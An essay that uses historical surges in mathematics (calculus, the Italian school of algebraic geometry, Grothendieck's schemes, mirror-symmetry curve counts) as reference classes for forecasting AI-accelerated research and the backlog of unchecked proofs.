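# Past surges in mathematical output as reference classes for AI-accelerated research

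## What does it take to forecast AI research from past surges in mathematics?

A surge in mathematical output is a period in which mathematicians in a field produce results much faster than before. Computers, ideas from physics, programmes shared among many people, and new formalisms such as the calculus have all set off surges. Each surge left behind claims that nobody had properly checked, and checking them took years or decades.

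Artificial intelligence (AI) has brought on the latest surge in mathematics. OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow with a million-dollar prize, by the time Weinreich revised *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), an essay against the use of AI in the subject. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the Fields Medal winner Hugo Duminil-Copin said in late 2025 that AI helped mainly with writing and transcription, but by August 2026 he reported that the best models surpassed him on some tasks. Success is still patchy. In *frontiermath erdos*, the research group Epoch AI gave five AIs 68 open problems and $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four AIs solved none.

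The phrase "AI research acceleration" can mean two things. In research done with AI, a mathematician or chemist gets results sooner because software does part of the work. In research on AI, AI systems do part of the work of building better AI systems, so AI improves faster. This is usually called AI R&D acceleration. The surge in mathematics is an example of research done with AI. Using it to forecast research on AI takes a further step, because an AI researcher's typical claim, such as that a new training method makes a model more capable, rests on experiments rather than proof. Weinreich suspects the two are more closely linked, because the companies' real aim is to automate AI research and theorems are good publicity along the way.

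### Forecasting from similar cases

Suppose a builder adds up the days for plumbing, tiles and cabinets and estimates that a family's new kitchen will take six weeks. A neighbour finds that, of the last ten kitchens on the street, the typical one took eleven weeks and two took more than twenty. The builder is taking the inside view, forecasting from the details of the case at hand, while the neighbour is taking the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar cases. The ten kitchens are the reference class, the past cases judged similar enough to the new one to forecast from. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended forecasting from similar past cases, because people who plan from the details of their own project tend to leave out delays they cannot picture in advance.

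Choosing the reference class is harder than reading off its record. Whether the neighbour should count the two slow kitchens, where the builders found asbestos, depends on the age of the family's house. A class of all the kitchens in the country would be large but full of jobs unlike this one, while a class of kitchens by the same builder in houses of the same age might contain only one job. Somebody has to decide which similarities matter, and that decision is itself inside-view reasoning.

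Past surges in mathematics are hard to use as a reference class because there are only a handful and they differ in almost every respect. Tanya Klowden and Terence Tao (2026) argue in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that earlier tools such as the internet and typesetting software mostly changed how scholars communicate results, whereas AI can produce them. If so, periods when results themselves came faster are a better guide than the arrival of email. In a talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao also compared the present moment to genetics, where new sequencing methods turned a shortage of data into an abundance.

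### How a claim becomes a theorem

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but cannot yet prove. A proof derives the statement from others that everyone already accepts. Someone who finds a proof usually posts it online as a preprint, a paper that no journal has vetted, and then sends it to a journal. The editor looks for one or more specialists, called referees, to read the paper and recommend that the journal accept it, reject it or ask for changes. Referees work unpaid and get little credit. The lag is the time from the announcement of a claim to a proof that specialists accept.

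Finding referees is slow in every science. Editors sent an average of 2.7 invitations for each review they secured in 2017, and authors waited about 13 weeks for a first decision, according to *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026). Weinreich writes that mathematics editors often struggle to find even one referee for excellent work.

A referee's approval doesn't mean that somebody checked each line. Klowden and Tao write that papers in some fields now routinely pass a hundred pages, and that only the most prominent results reliably get a line-by-line reading. For other papers, experienced readers rely on what the two call smell, which means judging whether the argument has a clear strategy and whether it deals with the difficulties where an expert would expect them. This worked fairly well because people with poor intuition also tended to write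 proofs with visible flaws. AI systems break that connection because they can write a polished argument that contains an elementary mistake, such as treating every odd number as prime.

Mathematical proofs are reliable because anyone can, in principle, insist on more detail until a dispute comes down to a single step. In 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson announced that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict one another, which would have been a catastrophe for mathematics. Others pointed out a subtle flaw, and Nelson agreed and withdrew the claim.

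A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof that the author, or an AI, has written in a computer language such as Lean. Such a proof is called a formal proof, and turning an ordinary written proof into one is called formalisation. Users have to trust the kernel, the small part of the program that decides whether a proof passes. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that formalising a proof takes five to ten times as long as writing it. Formalisation also relies on a large shared library. Mathlib, the standard library for Lean, has about two million lines of code, according to Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, a student's account of the changing field.

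Lean's kernel cannot check whether a coded theorem means what mathematicians intended. If a programmer mistakenly defines "prime number" so that no number qualifies, Lean will certify that every prime is divisible by ten, because there is no prime to serve as a counterexample. Whether the theorem has its intended meaning is the question of statement match, and a person has to judge it. In *Discussion*, a forum thread that Kevin Buzzard (2025) opened on AI-written proofs, the mathematician Timothy Chow observed that Lean code which compiles consistently can be wrong only if the theorem is not the one it appears to be or the trusted software has a serious bug.

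### Generating, checking and digesting

Tao divides work on a problem into three stages. Generation is finding an argument, verification is checking that it is correct, and digestion is understanding the proof, explaining it and reusing its ideas. When people did all of this by hand, the stages ran at roughly compatible speeds, partly because they overlapped. Someone who spends a year finding a proof has usually checked most of it along the way and understands it by the end.

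In spring 2026 Tao wrote on the social network Mathstodon that mathematics was moving from proof scarcity to proof abundance, with a "strong (and growing) impedance mismatch" between the stages of research. The phrase comes from electrical engineering and describes connected parts that are poorly matched. The evidence came from a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, which collects problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific Hungarian mathematician. Its list of AI contributions had nearly twenty full or partial solutions awaiting assessment, up from one or two at a time. The numbers are small, but the increase was roughly tenfold and came soon after the release of a single model, GPT 5.5.

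By August, Tao (2026) had added three stages to the scheme in *Mathematics in the age of AI*: a readable write-up, acceptance by other mathematicians, and finally inclusion in textbooks. He expects proofs to pile up before each of these stages and regards the last as the slowest and most valuable. A formal proof does not speed up that last stage. For example, the mathematician Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, reported having no intention of reading the Lean proof that ChatGPT had generated for a result in set theory.

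Weinreich thinks it is a mistake to treat generating and digesting mathematics as separate stages that can be split between machines and people, because mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves. Checking a flood of AI papers also sounds boring, and Weinreich doubts that enough people will volunteer. Simple arithmetic can help assess that doubt.

### A model of the backlog

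The backlog is the number of announced claims that nobody has checked yet. Suppose claims arrive at a rate of *a* per month, and people and machines together check *c* per month. While any claims remain unchecked, the backlog changes by *a* − *c* each month, so it shrinks if *c* is larger than *a*. If checkers take claims in order of arrival, a new claim waits about as many months as the backlog divided by *c*. The figures in the examples are invented.

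How long it takes to recover from a one-off surge of claims depends on checkers' spare capacity, which may be a small part of their total capacity. Suppose ten claims arrive each month and checkers can handle twelve, so there is no backlog. Then a company releases 120 claims in a day. If claims are checked in order, one that arrives the next morning waits 120 / 12 = 10 months. The backlog takes 120 / 2 = 60 months to clear, because ordinary claims keep arriving and leave room for only two extra checks a month. If checkers could handle twenty claims a month, it would clear in a year.

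In the next example, claims arrive at 10 a month in the first year, and the rate doubles every year to reach 80 a month in the fourth. Checkers can initially handle 8 a month. The table shows how many months a claim arriving at the end of each year waits under three assumptions about capacity.

| Year | Arrivals per month | Capacity stays at 8 | Capacity grows by half each year | Capacity doubles each year |
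|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 69 | 21 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 80 | 177 | 38 | 5.6 |

If checking capacity stays fixed, the wait for a claim to be checked reaches almost fifteen years. If capacity grows by 50% a year, the wait still lengthens, but more slowly. If capacity doubles along with arrivals, the backlog rises from 24 claims to 360, but the wait never exceeds six months. Even checkers who could handle 80 claims a month from the start would fall behind in the fifth year if their capacity never grew.

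In the long run, the wait keeps growing unless capacity grows at least as fast as arrivals. Suppose arrivals grow at a steady rate *g* and capacity grows at a slower rate *h*. The backlog soon consists mostly of recent claims and grows at about *g*, so the backlog divided by capacity grows at about *g* − *h*. The true wait is shorter, since capacity continues to grow while a claim is in the queue, but it also rises without limit. If the two rates are equal, the wait settles at a constant, and if capacity grows faster, the backlog eventually vanishes.

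Models of academic publishing also suggest that the effect of a surge in papers depends on whether journals' capacity keeps pace with submissions. In *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a mathematical model of refereeing, delays lengthen whenever AI writing increases submissions faster than AI increases reviewing capacity. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025) simulates publishing with a fixed number of places in journals, and suggests that much of the resulting backlog would ease if places grew in proportion to submissions. It also suggests that this growth is probably not possible because there are too few reviewers.

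For mathematics, the disagreement is over how *c* will change. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, assume that it will barely change. They argue that the cost of generating a certified claim is falling towards zero, but that each claim still needs hours from a specialist who can judge whether the formal statement matches the intended one. They take the supply of these specialists as fixed for years at a time, though they concede it may grow over decades. Formalisation, however, has become much faster. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), Tao reported in June 2026 that AI was finishing tasks within hours in a number theory project where skilled volunteers had recently needed weeks. Both accounts can be right, because a claim has to pass several kinds of check and the slowest one sets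 *c*.

The model also treats *a* and *c* as independent, which is probably too optimistic, because referees are volunteers and can stop. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models peer review as an economy in which reviewers offer time according to how much good they expect it to do. In that model, total reviewing capacity stagnates or falls past a certain level of AI capability, even if editors make the best possible decisions. The pressure is already visible at the publisher Springer Nature, where the paper reports that submissions grew by more than 30% in 2025, to 3.1 million.

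Checkers also do not take claims in order. When an OpenAI model refuted a famous conjecture of Erdős in May 2026, five mathematicians published their own checked and digested version the same day, as Kallel and El Louadi recount. A minor lemma posted that afternoon may still be waiting. An average wait of six months can therefore include claims checked within a day and claims that are never checked.

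## What happened when new formalisms ran ahead of their proofs?

A formalism is a notation with rules for working in it, such as long division or algebra. A new one can let ordinary mathematicians solve problems that the best of the previous generation could not. The rules often give right answers long before anybody can explain why, and calculus is the oldest large example of this.

### Calculus

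Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus separately in the late seventeenth century, and Leibniz published first, in 1684. Until then, finding the slope of a curve at a point required a new argument for each kind of curve. Calculus replaced those arguments with a few rules that a student could learn.

To find the slope of the curve y = x², Newton let x grow by a tiny amount *o*. The height grows from x² to (x + o)², which is x² + 2xo + o², so the rise is 2xo + o². Dividing the rise by *o*, the distance moved sideways, gives 2x + o. Newton then let *o* vanish, which leaves a slope of 2x, or 6 at x = 3.

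The philosopher George Berkeley attacked the last step in *The Analyst* in 1734. Newton divides by *o*, so *o* can't be zero, but a line later he treats it as zero. Berkeley pointed out that if *o* were zero from the start, the rise would also be zero and the calculation would give no slope. He argued that a mathematician who replaces an assumption with its opposite partway through must give up whatever followed from the first assumption, including the 2x.

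Berkeley wrote that he had "no Controversy about your Conclusions", and he tried to explain how bad logic could lead to them. His example was again y = x². The tangent at x meets the horizontal axis at a distance x/2 back from the point below the curve. A line through two points of the curve, a distance *v* apart horizontally, meets the axis at a distance x²/(2x + v). For x = 1 and v = 0.1 that is 0.476, while the tangent's distance is 0.5. According to Berkeley, mathematicians made one error by treating the two distances as equal and an opposite error by dropping *v*, and the errors cancelled. In a companion example, his explanation is circular, because he showed that the errors cancel by using an ancient theorem about tangents to parabolas, which amounts to knowing the answer already. The web page *George Berkeley* credits the historian Kirsti Andersen with analysing this circularity.

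The modern answer is that *o* never becomes zero. The quotient 2x + o differs from 2x by *o*, so for any margin of error, every smaller *o* gives a quotient within that margin of 2x. The slope is the only number with this property. Augustin-Louis Cauchy based a textbook on limits of this kind in 1821, 87 years after Berkeley's attack, and Karl Weierstrass expressed the margins as explicit inequalities in lectures in Berlin a few decades later. The Mathematical Association of America credits Berkeley with helping to prompt earlier attempts by Colin Maclaurin and others to find firmer foundations.

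Mathematicians could use calculus before it was rigorously proved because they had other ways to test their answers. They could check that the slope of x² at 3 is 6 by computing (3.001² − 9)/0.001, which gives 6.001, and astronomers could compare predicted orbits with the sky. Berkeley thought these checks were the problem, because users of the method came to mistake a useful rule for a proven truth and were "earnest rather to go on fast and far".

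Infinite series were harder to test. Leonhard Euler, the most prolific mathematician of the eighteenth century, knew that 1/(1 + x) equals 1 − x + x² − x³ and so on when x lies between −1 and 1. Setting x = 1 gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … = 1/2, although the running totals alternate between 1 and 0. In the 1750s Euler defended such sums by the rule that a series has the value of the expression it came from. The rule works well until two expressions lead to the same series, when it can give conflicting values. The French mathematician Jean-Charles Callet noticed that (1 + x)/(1 + x + x²) expands to 1 − x² + x³ − x⁵ + x⁶ and so on, which at x = 1 also becomes 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, but with the value 2/3.

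Joseph-Louis Lagrange replied that the missing powers of x should count as zeros, so that Callet's series is 1 + 0 − 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 + …. In 1890, about 135 years after Euler's defence, Ernesto Cesàro defined the sum of such a series as the long-run average of its running totals. Lagrange's answer agrees with this definition. The totals of Euler's series average 1/2, while those of Callet's, with the zeros included, are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … and average 2/3.

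In the 1821 textbook, Cauchy refused to give divergent series any sum at all. The same book contained a theorem that a convergent series of continuous functions always has a continuous sum. A continuous function is one whose graph has no jumps. In 1826 the young Norwegian Niels Henrik Abel, who was working on a rigorous proof of the binomial theorem, remarked that Cauchy's theorem "suffers exceptions". Abel's exception was

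sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − …

Every term is a smooth wave. The sum equals x/2 for x between −π and π, so it climbs towards 1.57 as x approaches π. At π itself every term is zero, so the sum drops to 0.

The series converges at each point, but more and more slowly as x approaches π. At a distance 1/n short of π, the terms after the first *n* still add up to about 0.6, whether *n* is ten or a million. The missing condition is uniform convergence, which means that for any given accuracy, the same number of terms is enough at every x. With this condition, the theorem has a short proof. Some finite number of terms adds up to within 0.001 of the full sum at every x. The sum of those terms is continuous, so a small enough move in x changes it by less than 0.001 and changes the full sum by at most 0.003. The same argument works for any other margin, so the full sum cannot jump.

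Philipp Seidel and George Stokes published further exceptions to Cauchy's claim in the 1840s, according to *A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011). *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) recounts that Cauchy said nothing on the subject for decades, then published a revised statement in 1853 with an example like Abel's. *Where did the examples of Abel's continuity theorem go?* (2020) dates the real correction to Weierstrass's notion of uniform convergence. The false sentence in a leading textbook drew its first objection after five years and was repaired after about thirty.

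Historians still disagree about whether Cauchy's 1821 theorem was false. In 1853 Cauchy required the series to converge "always", and used the point x = 1/n to show that the exceptions fail this test. According to *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022), the logician Abraham Robinson, who gave infinitely small numbers a rigorous basis in the 1960s, read the 1821 theorem as wrong and the 1853 one as correct, because the later condition covers points infinitely close to the ordinary ones. Others think the new word only clarified what Cauchy had meant all along, though *Cauchy's continuum* (2011) quotes his remark that the statement needed modifying. Older histories credit Cauchy with introducing uniform convergence in 1853, but *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) objects that he reasoned with infinitesimals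 and used nothing like the modern definition. This is a two-century-old question of statement match, since nobody can be sure which theorem Cauchy claimed without an agreed definition of convergence.

### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

Algebraic geometry studies the solutions of polynomial equations. An equation in two unknowns, such as y² = x³ + x, defines a curve, and an equation in three defines a surface. Because the unknowns may be complex numbers, an algebraic surface has four real dimensions, so nobody can draw one. By the 1880s mathematicians understood curves well and sorted them by genus, a whole number that counts holes. Surfaces looked so unruly that Max Noether used to say God had created the curves and the Devil the surfaces.

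Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques classified algebraic surfaces within about two decades. Castelnuovo found a simple numerical test for whether a surface can be parametrised by two free variables, and by 1914 Enriques had sorted all surfaces into four broad classes. In 1906 Francesco Severi proved that the curves on a surface, up to continuous deformation, can all be built from a finite set of them. Severi published 89 works between 1900 and 1918, according to *Francesco Severi* (Ciliberto and Sallent Del Colombo, 2018).

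They worked much as experimental scientists do. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022) quotes a 1928 lecture in which Castelnuovo described sorting imagined surfaces into two display cases, one for the well-behaved and one for the irregular. The two geometers guessed properties that surfaces in both cases should share, tested the guesses on new examples, and tried to prove only those that survived. At first they acknowledged gaps in their proofs. In 1889, for example, Castelnuovo told readers that he was using an unproved principle about counting solutions. Felix Klein justified it by topology three years later, and Severi gave an algebraic proof in 1921.

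Enriques felt less need for proofs. On a walk, after he and the student Fabio Conforto had failed to prove a statement, Conforto admitted that he didn't see why it was true. Enriques pointed a stick at a little dog on a window sill and said it was as if Conforto couldn't see the dog. Geometers of this period also relied on a "principle of continuity", according to the encyclopedia article *Italian school of algebraic geometry*. The principle held that whatever is true up to the limit is true at the limit. Nobody had stated it precisely or proved it, and Abel had shown a century earlier how that kind of reasoning fails.

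The Italian school's most famous gap was in its proof of what its members called the Fundamental Theorem. On surfaces they called irregular, curves come in continuous families that no single system of equations captures. According to the theorem, these families vary with exactly *q* free parameters, where *q*, the surface's irregularity, is the difference between two natural ways of extending the genus from curves to surfaces.

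In 1904 Enriques looked at curves infinitely close to a given curve and correctly counted *q* directions in which the curve could begin to move, as Mumford (2011) shows in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*. But a curve that can begin to move may be unable to continue. The equation x² = 0 is a simple example of the problem. If x moves from the solution 0 to a tiny *o*, the left side becomes o², which calculus discards, so the equation still seems to hold. Yet no number other than 0 has a square of 0, so x cannot actually move. Enriques had not ruled out that the curve was similarly stuck in some of the *q* directions.

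Other mathematicians accepted the proof for about fifteen years. *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) is the main source for the history of later attempts.

| Year | Author of the proof | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Enriques | Severi found an unjustified assumption in 1921 |
| 1905 | Severi | Severi found the same fault in it in 1921 |
| 1910 | Henri Poincaré | Sound, but used analysis, which the Italians thought foreign to the problem |
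| 1938 | Beniamino Segre | Severi found that it failed beyond repair |
| 1942 | Enriques | Severi criticised it the same year; the idea was right but the definitions were missing |
| 1942 | Severi | Severi found a radical error soon afterwards |
| 1966 | David Mumford | Accepted |

Severi claimed in 1934 that finitely many parameters can describe all the groups of points on a surface, if two groups count as the same whenever one can be moved to the other in a certain simple way. Mumford proved in 1968 that this is false for a large class of surfaces. In 1940 Ugo Morin claimed that every smooth cubic fourfold, the four-dimensional solution set of a single equation of degree three, can be parametrised by four free variables. In *False theorems in print?* (1994), Mumford passed on a letter in which the number theorist Barry Mazur recalled seeing at once, with Joe Harris, that the paper had to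 be wrong. One of Harris's students found the error.

### Why specialists could not tell good results from bad

Mazur's letter also mentions a later paper by Gino Fano that often cites Morin's but never refers to the part with the mistake. So insiders could probably sense which claims to avoid. But Fano didn't publish a warning, and outsiders had no way to know which half of Morin's paper to trust.

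In most mathematics, a counterexample leads back to a faulty step, which the author then has to fix or withdraw. De Toffoli and Fontanari think the Italian school's proofs often lacked the detail for this. When experts found a gap, they could disagree about whether it was a harmless omission or invalidated the proof. In 1945 Enriques still described an earlier attempt as "substantially right, even if it is not rigorously complete", and Mumford's later reconstruction supports that judgement, but Severi used similar language for arguments that could not be repaired.

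Experts therefore judged papers by their overall strategy and by who had written them, which is close to what Klowden and Tao call "smell". This worked well for Enriques, whose intuitions rarely failed, but it misled people about Severi, because he had proved deep and correct theorems before 1914 and kept writing with the same confidence afterwards. Severi was also the only mathematician in Mussolini's Accademia d'Italia and, from 1939, president for life of the national institute for advanced mathematics. De Toffoli and Fontanari argue that his position made it harder for the community to correct its mistakes.

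The uncertainty spread to work by others. Severi claimed in 1921 that plane curves of a given degree with a given number of simple crossings form a single connected family, but his proof had a gap. Oscar Zariski relied on the claim in 1929 to prove a theorem about the space around such curves, so his proof was incomplete too. The theorem lacked a valid proof until around 1980, when William Fulton and Pierre Deligne proved it without using Severi's claim. Harris proved the claim itself in 1986.

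Historians and mathematicians give different accounts of how the school declined. Mumford (1994), in *Re: Errors in Mathematics*, blamed Severi, whom he called "a fascist with a dictatorial temperament". He described Castelnuovo as wholly rigorous, said Enriques was open about gaps and had published nothing false that he knew of, and called Severi's books of the 1930s and 1940s "full of garbage". The encyclopedia article dates the first slackening earlier, to Enriques. Ciliberto and Sallent Del Colombo place the break at the First World War, after which Severi took less care over proofs. Their dividing line is two appendices in Severi's 1921 textbook, which set much of the later agenda for the theory of curves but contain many incorrect assertions. However, the appendices draw largely on a paper Severi published in 1915, which weakens the case for the war as a cause.

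Nastasi and Rogora (2020) emphasize institutions, arguing that the push for self-sufficiency in the 1930s, which Severi personified, cut Rome's mathematicians off from foreign colleagues who would have renewed the school. Racial laws also drove Enriques and Segre out of their posts in 1938. De Toffoli and Fontanari find the weakness in the method itself, which only people with Enriques's eye could use and nobody could fully teach. The faulty proofs of 1904 and 1905 support this view, since they predate the war, fascism and Severi's power. But the same method had produced the classification. It seems most likely that the method allowed errors to build up, and that Severi's authority and Italy's isolation kept others from correcting them.

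### The rebuilding

The tools for repair came from German algebra. In his lecture *The Historical Development of Algebraic Geometry*, Dieudonné (2018) described how German algebraists realised in the early twentieth century that algebra need not be about ordinary numbers, and began around 1920 to do algebraic geometry over arbitrary number systems. From the late 1920s Bartel van der Waerden used the new algebra to define ideas that the Italians had taken for granted, such as the multiplicity of an intersection, which is the number of times it should be counted. For example, the parabola y = x² touches the line y = 0 at a single point, which has to count twice for the total number of intersections to come out right. The multiplicity is easy to see in simple cases, but in higher dimensions, or where surfaces cross at singular points, it depends on the definition.

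Zariski surveyed the Italian theory in *Algebraic Surfaces* (1935), and the gaps he found led him to rebuild the subject on commutative algebra. In 1940 André Weil announced a result about counting the points on curves, with a proof that relied on the Italian theory. He wrote *Foundations of Algebraic Geometry* (1946) to supply the missing base. The central idea of his proof had been right from the start, but he didn't publish the complete version until 1948, eight years after the announcement.

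In the 1960s Kunihiko Kodaira proved the classification of surfaces again with modern analysis and extended it to surfaces that polynomial equations can't define. Enriques's four classes, Castelnuovo's test and Severi's 1906 theorem all survived. Some of Severi's later claims turned out to be false, and others weren't proved for decades. Nobody seems to have counted what share of the school's published results held up. In 1994 Mumford wrote that people were still occasionally dredging "this morass" for correct results. *Two Letters by Guido Castelnuovo* (Ciliberto and Fontanari, 2022) reports that one algebraic proof Castelnuovo had hoped for, about two ways of measuring irregularity, came only in the 1980s, from Deligne and Luc Illusie.

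### Schemes and the Weil conjectures

Alexander Grothendieck announced a new foundation for algebraic geometry in 1958. Its basic object is the scheme, which can distinguish equations that have the same solutions. In older geometry, x = 0 and x² = 0 describe the same point, because 0 is the only solution to each. A scheme also includes the algebra of functions on the solutions. For x = 0, the only functions are constants. For x² = 0, they have the form a + bx, where x² is zero but x is not, so the second scheme is a point that extends infinitesimally in one direction.

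This also gives a new answer to Berkeley. If *o* is a quantity whose square is exactly zero, then (x + o)² = x² + 2xo, with no *o*² term to discard. The slope is 2x, the coefficient of *o*, and finding it doesn't require dividing by *o*.

Mumford used schemes to settle the Fundamental Theorem in 1966. The families of curves on a surface form a scheme with *q* infinitesimal directions. The remaining question, which had troubled Enriques, was whether each direction extends to an actual family of curves. A theorem of Pierre Cartier guarantees that it does for schemes of this type over ordinary numbers, which completes the proof. Jun-ichi Igusa had found in 1955 that the Fundamental Theorem is false over some other number systems, where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. Any correct proof must therefore use the fact that the numbers are ordinary, and Mumford's does so when it applies Cartier's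 theorem.

The comparison is unusually direct because it concerns the same theorem in two formalisms. Mumford had advantages that Enriques lacked in 1904. Poincaré had shown that the theorem was true, and forty years of failed proofs had identified the hard step. Even so, Mumford later judged that Enriques had found a nearly complete geometric proof by the 1930s, with the right ideas about infinitesimals at about Leibniz's level of rigour. Enriques lacked the definitions needed to make those ideas rigorous.

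Schemes also served a larger aim. In 1949 Weil had published a set of conjectures about counting solutions of equations in finite number systems. Take y² = x³ + x in the arithmetic of remainders after division by 5, where 3 + 4 = 2. There are three solutions, in which x is 0, 2 or 3 and y is 0, plus one point at infinity, so the count is 4. Mathematicians can enlarge this system to one with 25 elements, then 125 and so on, and the counts become 32 and 148. They all come from the pair of complex numbers 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i. To get the count, add 1 to the size of the system and subtract the sum of the matching powers of the pair:

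5 + 1 − 2 = 4, 25 + 1 + 6 = 32, 125 + 1 + 22 = 148.

Both numbers have absolute value √5, which limits how far the counts can deviate. Weil had proved such statements for all curves. He conjectured that similar statements hold for equations in any number of unknowns, and that the shape of the solutions over the complex numbers determines how many special numbers of each size there are.

Weil saw that his conjectures would follow from a version of cohomology, the topologists' theory of shape, that worked for finite number systems. Grothendieck set out to build one. He and Jean Dieudonné published the foundations in eight volumes from 1960, covering only four of thirteen planned chapters, and seminars near Paris produced thousands of pages more. Bernard Dwork proved the first conjecture by other means in 1960, before the new cohomology was ready. Grothendieck and collaborators including Michael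 Artin built it in the early 1960s and used it to prove most of the rest. Deligne proved the last and hardest part, about the sizes of the numbers involved, in a 35-page paper in 1974.

Deligne's proof combined the new cohomology with an older method of cutting a space into slices and an idea from the theory of modular forms. Grothendieck had planned a different route, which went through further conjectures. Specialists accepted the proof quickly, since its ingredients had precise definitions that many of them had learned in the seminars. But checking everything from the ground up meant reading far more than the paper's 35 pages, and part of the supporting material came out in print only in 1977. That year Deligne also published a shorter volume for readers who did not want to go through all the seminars.

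### What separated the two programmes

Weil had labelled his statements as conjectures, so the 25 years before Deligne's proof were not spent waiting for someone to check a claimed proof. Other mathematicians could still build on the conjectures if they stated that they were assuming them. In 1969 Deligne showed that Weil's conjectures implied one of Srinivasa Ramanujan's, so his 1974 proof established Ramanujan's conjecture too. Zariski had likewise built on Severi's claim of 1921, but Severi had called it a theorem.

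Labelling unproved claims takes little effort, and Castelnuovo was already doing it in 1889. Definitions take more work, but once intersection multiplicity or an infinitely near curve has been defined, two mathematicians who disagree can find the step where they differ. Enriques and Severi argued for decades without being able to do so. The scheme programme also had a seminar full of people who wrote up, reworked and taught one another's results, so knowledge of the method did not depend on one person's intuition. Sound theorems do not guarantee such a community. When William Thurston proved many results about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, in the 1970s, other mathematicians left the subject.

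Heavy definitions don't guarantee agreement either. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory (2012) came with an enormous new vocabulary. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix challenged one step of it in 2018, and the two sides could not agree on whether Scholze and Stix's simplified version was faithful to the original. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal for work in Grothendieck's tradition, learned in 1998 of a counterexample to a result he had published with Mikhail Kapranov, and for about fifteen years he continued to believe the counterexample was wrong. Grothendieck's definitions may have helped more because they were shared than because they were heavy.

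The Italian geometers could not have begun with definitions, because the algebra they would have needed hardly existed before the 1920s. Requiring a complete proof before publication would probably have delayed the classification of surfaces until after the Second World War. Kodaira and Mumford knew what to prove largely because Castelnuovo and Enriques had already found it. The Italians' speed became harmful when later work presented guesses in the same form as theorems, and others had to work out which were which.

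## How long did it take to prove what physicists predicted?

While algebraic geometers were learning to use schemes, physicists were developing string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings. The theory needs ten dimensions, and physicists supposed that the six we don't observe curl up into a space too small to see. Geometers could already describe the candidates for this space, called Calabi–Yau threefolds, with polynomial equations. In 1991 four physicists used string theory to predict how many curves of each degree lie on one such threefold. Geometers had firmly established only the first two numbers, and proving the whole list took about five years.

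### Counting curves on a quintic

A quintic threefold is the space of complex solutions to an equation of degree five in five unknowns, such as x₁⁵ + x₂⁵ + x₃⁵ + x₄⁵ + x₅⁵ = 0. The solution in which every unknown is zero is excluded, and two solutions count as the same point if one is a multiple of the other. The space has three complex dimensions, or six real ones.

A rational curve is one whose coordinates can all be written as polynomials in a single parameter. Its degree is the highest power of the parameter, so a line has degree one and a conic, such as an ellipse, has degree two. A typical quintic should contain finitely many rational curves of each degree, because there are as many unknowns as conditions. Five polynomials of degree *d* have 5(*d* + 1) coefficients. Four of these are redundant, since rescaling all five polynomials or changing the parameter leaves the curve the same,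 so 5*d* + 1 remain. Substituting the polynomials into the quintic's equation gives one polynomial of degree 5*d*, and the curve lies on the quintic only if all 5*d* + 1 of its coefficients are zero.

Herbert Clemens conjectured in 1984 that the number is finite for a general quintic. Some special quintics, such as the symmetrical one above, have infinitely many lines.

Geometers traditionally counted curves by moving the problem into an easier position. *Curve-Counting and Mirror Symmetry* (Clader, 2024) gives the example of counting the lines that meet four given lines in space. If the four lines are moved until the first two cross at P and the last two cross at Q, only two lines meet all four. One joins P to Q, and the other is where the plane of the first pair cuts the plane of the second. The answer is therefore two in general, provided that the count stays the same as the lines move.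 Hermann Schubert relied on that principle in the 1870s without proving it. David Hilbert included the missing proof in his 1900 list of major open problems, and mathematicians supplied it in the second half of the twentieth century.

Classical methods showed that a general quintic threefold contains 2,875 lines. Sheldon Katz counted its 609,250 conics in 1986. Counting the curves of each higher degree needed a new and much harder argument.

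### How the physicists got their numbers

In the late 1980s string theorists noticed that Calabi–Yau threefolds seem to come in pairs that lead to the same physics. The quintic's shape can vary in 101 independent ways and its size in one, and these numbers are swapped for its partner, or mirror. Brian Greene and Ronen Plesser built the mirror by taking quintics with many symmetries, merging points that a group of 125 symmetries exchanges, and smoothing the result. A quantity that is hard to compute on one member of a pair may be easy to compute on the other.

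Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes applied this to a quantity that, on the quintic, depends on the number of rational curves. If nₖ is the number of degree *k*, the quantity is the series

5 + n₁q + (8n₂ + n₁)q² + (27n₃ + n₁)q³ + …

A curve of degree *k* has weight k³ because the quantity involves three slices through the quintic, and the curve meets each slice in *k* points. The number of lines reappears in later terms because a string can wrap around a line more than once.

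On the mirror, the same series comes from integrals that satisfy a known differential equation, and the first term takes only a few lines of arithmetic. One integral gives the series f(z) = 1 + 120z + 113,400z² + …, where the coefficient of zⁿ is (5n)!/(n!)⁵. A second integral fixes how z depends on q, namely z = q − 770q² + …. The quantity is then

5 / [(1 − 3,125z) f(z)²] × [(q/z)(dz/dq)]³

To first order in q, the factor 1/(1 − 3,125z) contributes 3,125, the factor 1/f(z)² contributes −240, and the cube contributes −3 × 770 = −2,310. These contributions add up to 575, and 5 × 575 = 2,875, the number of lines.

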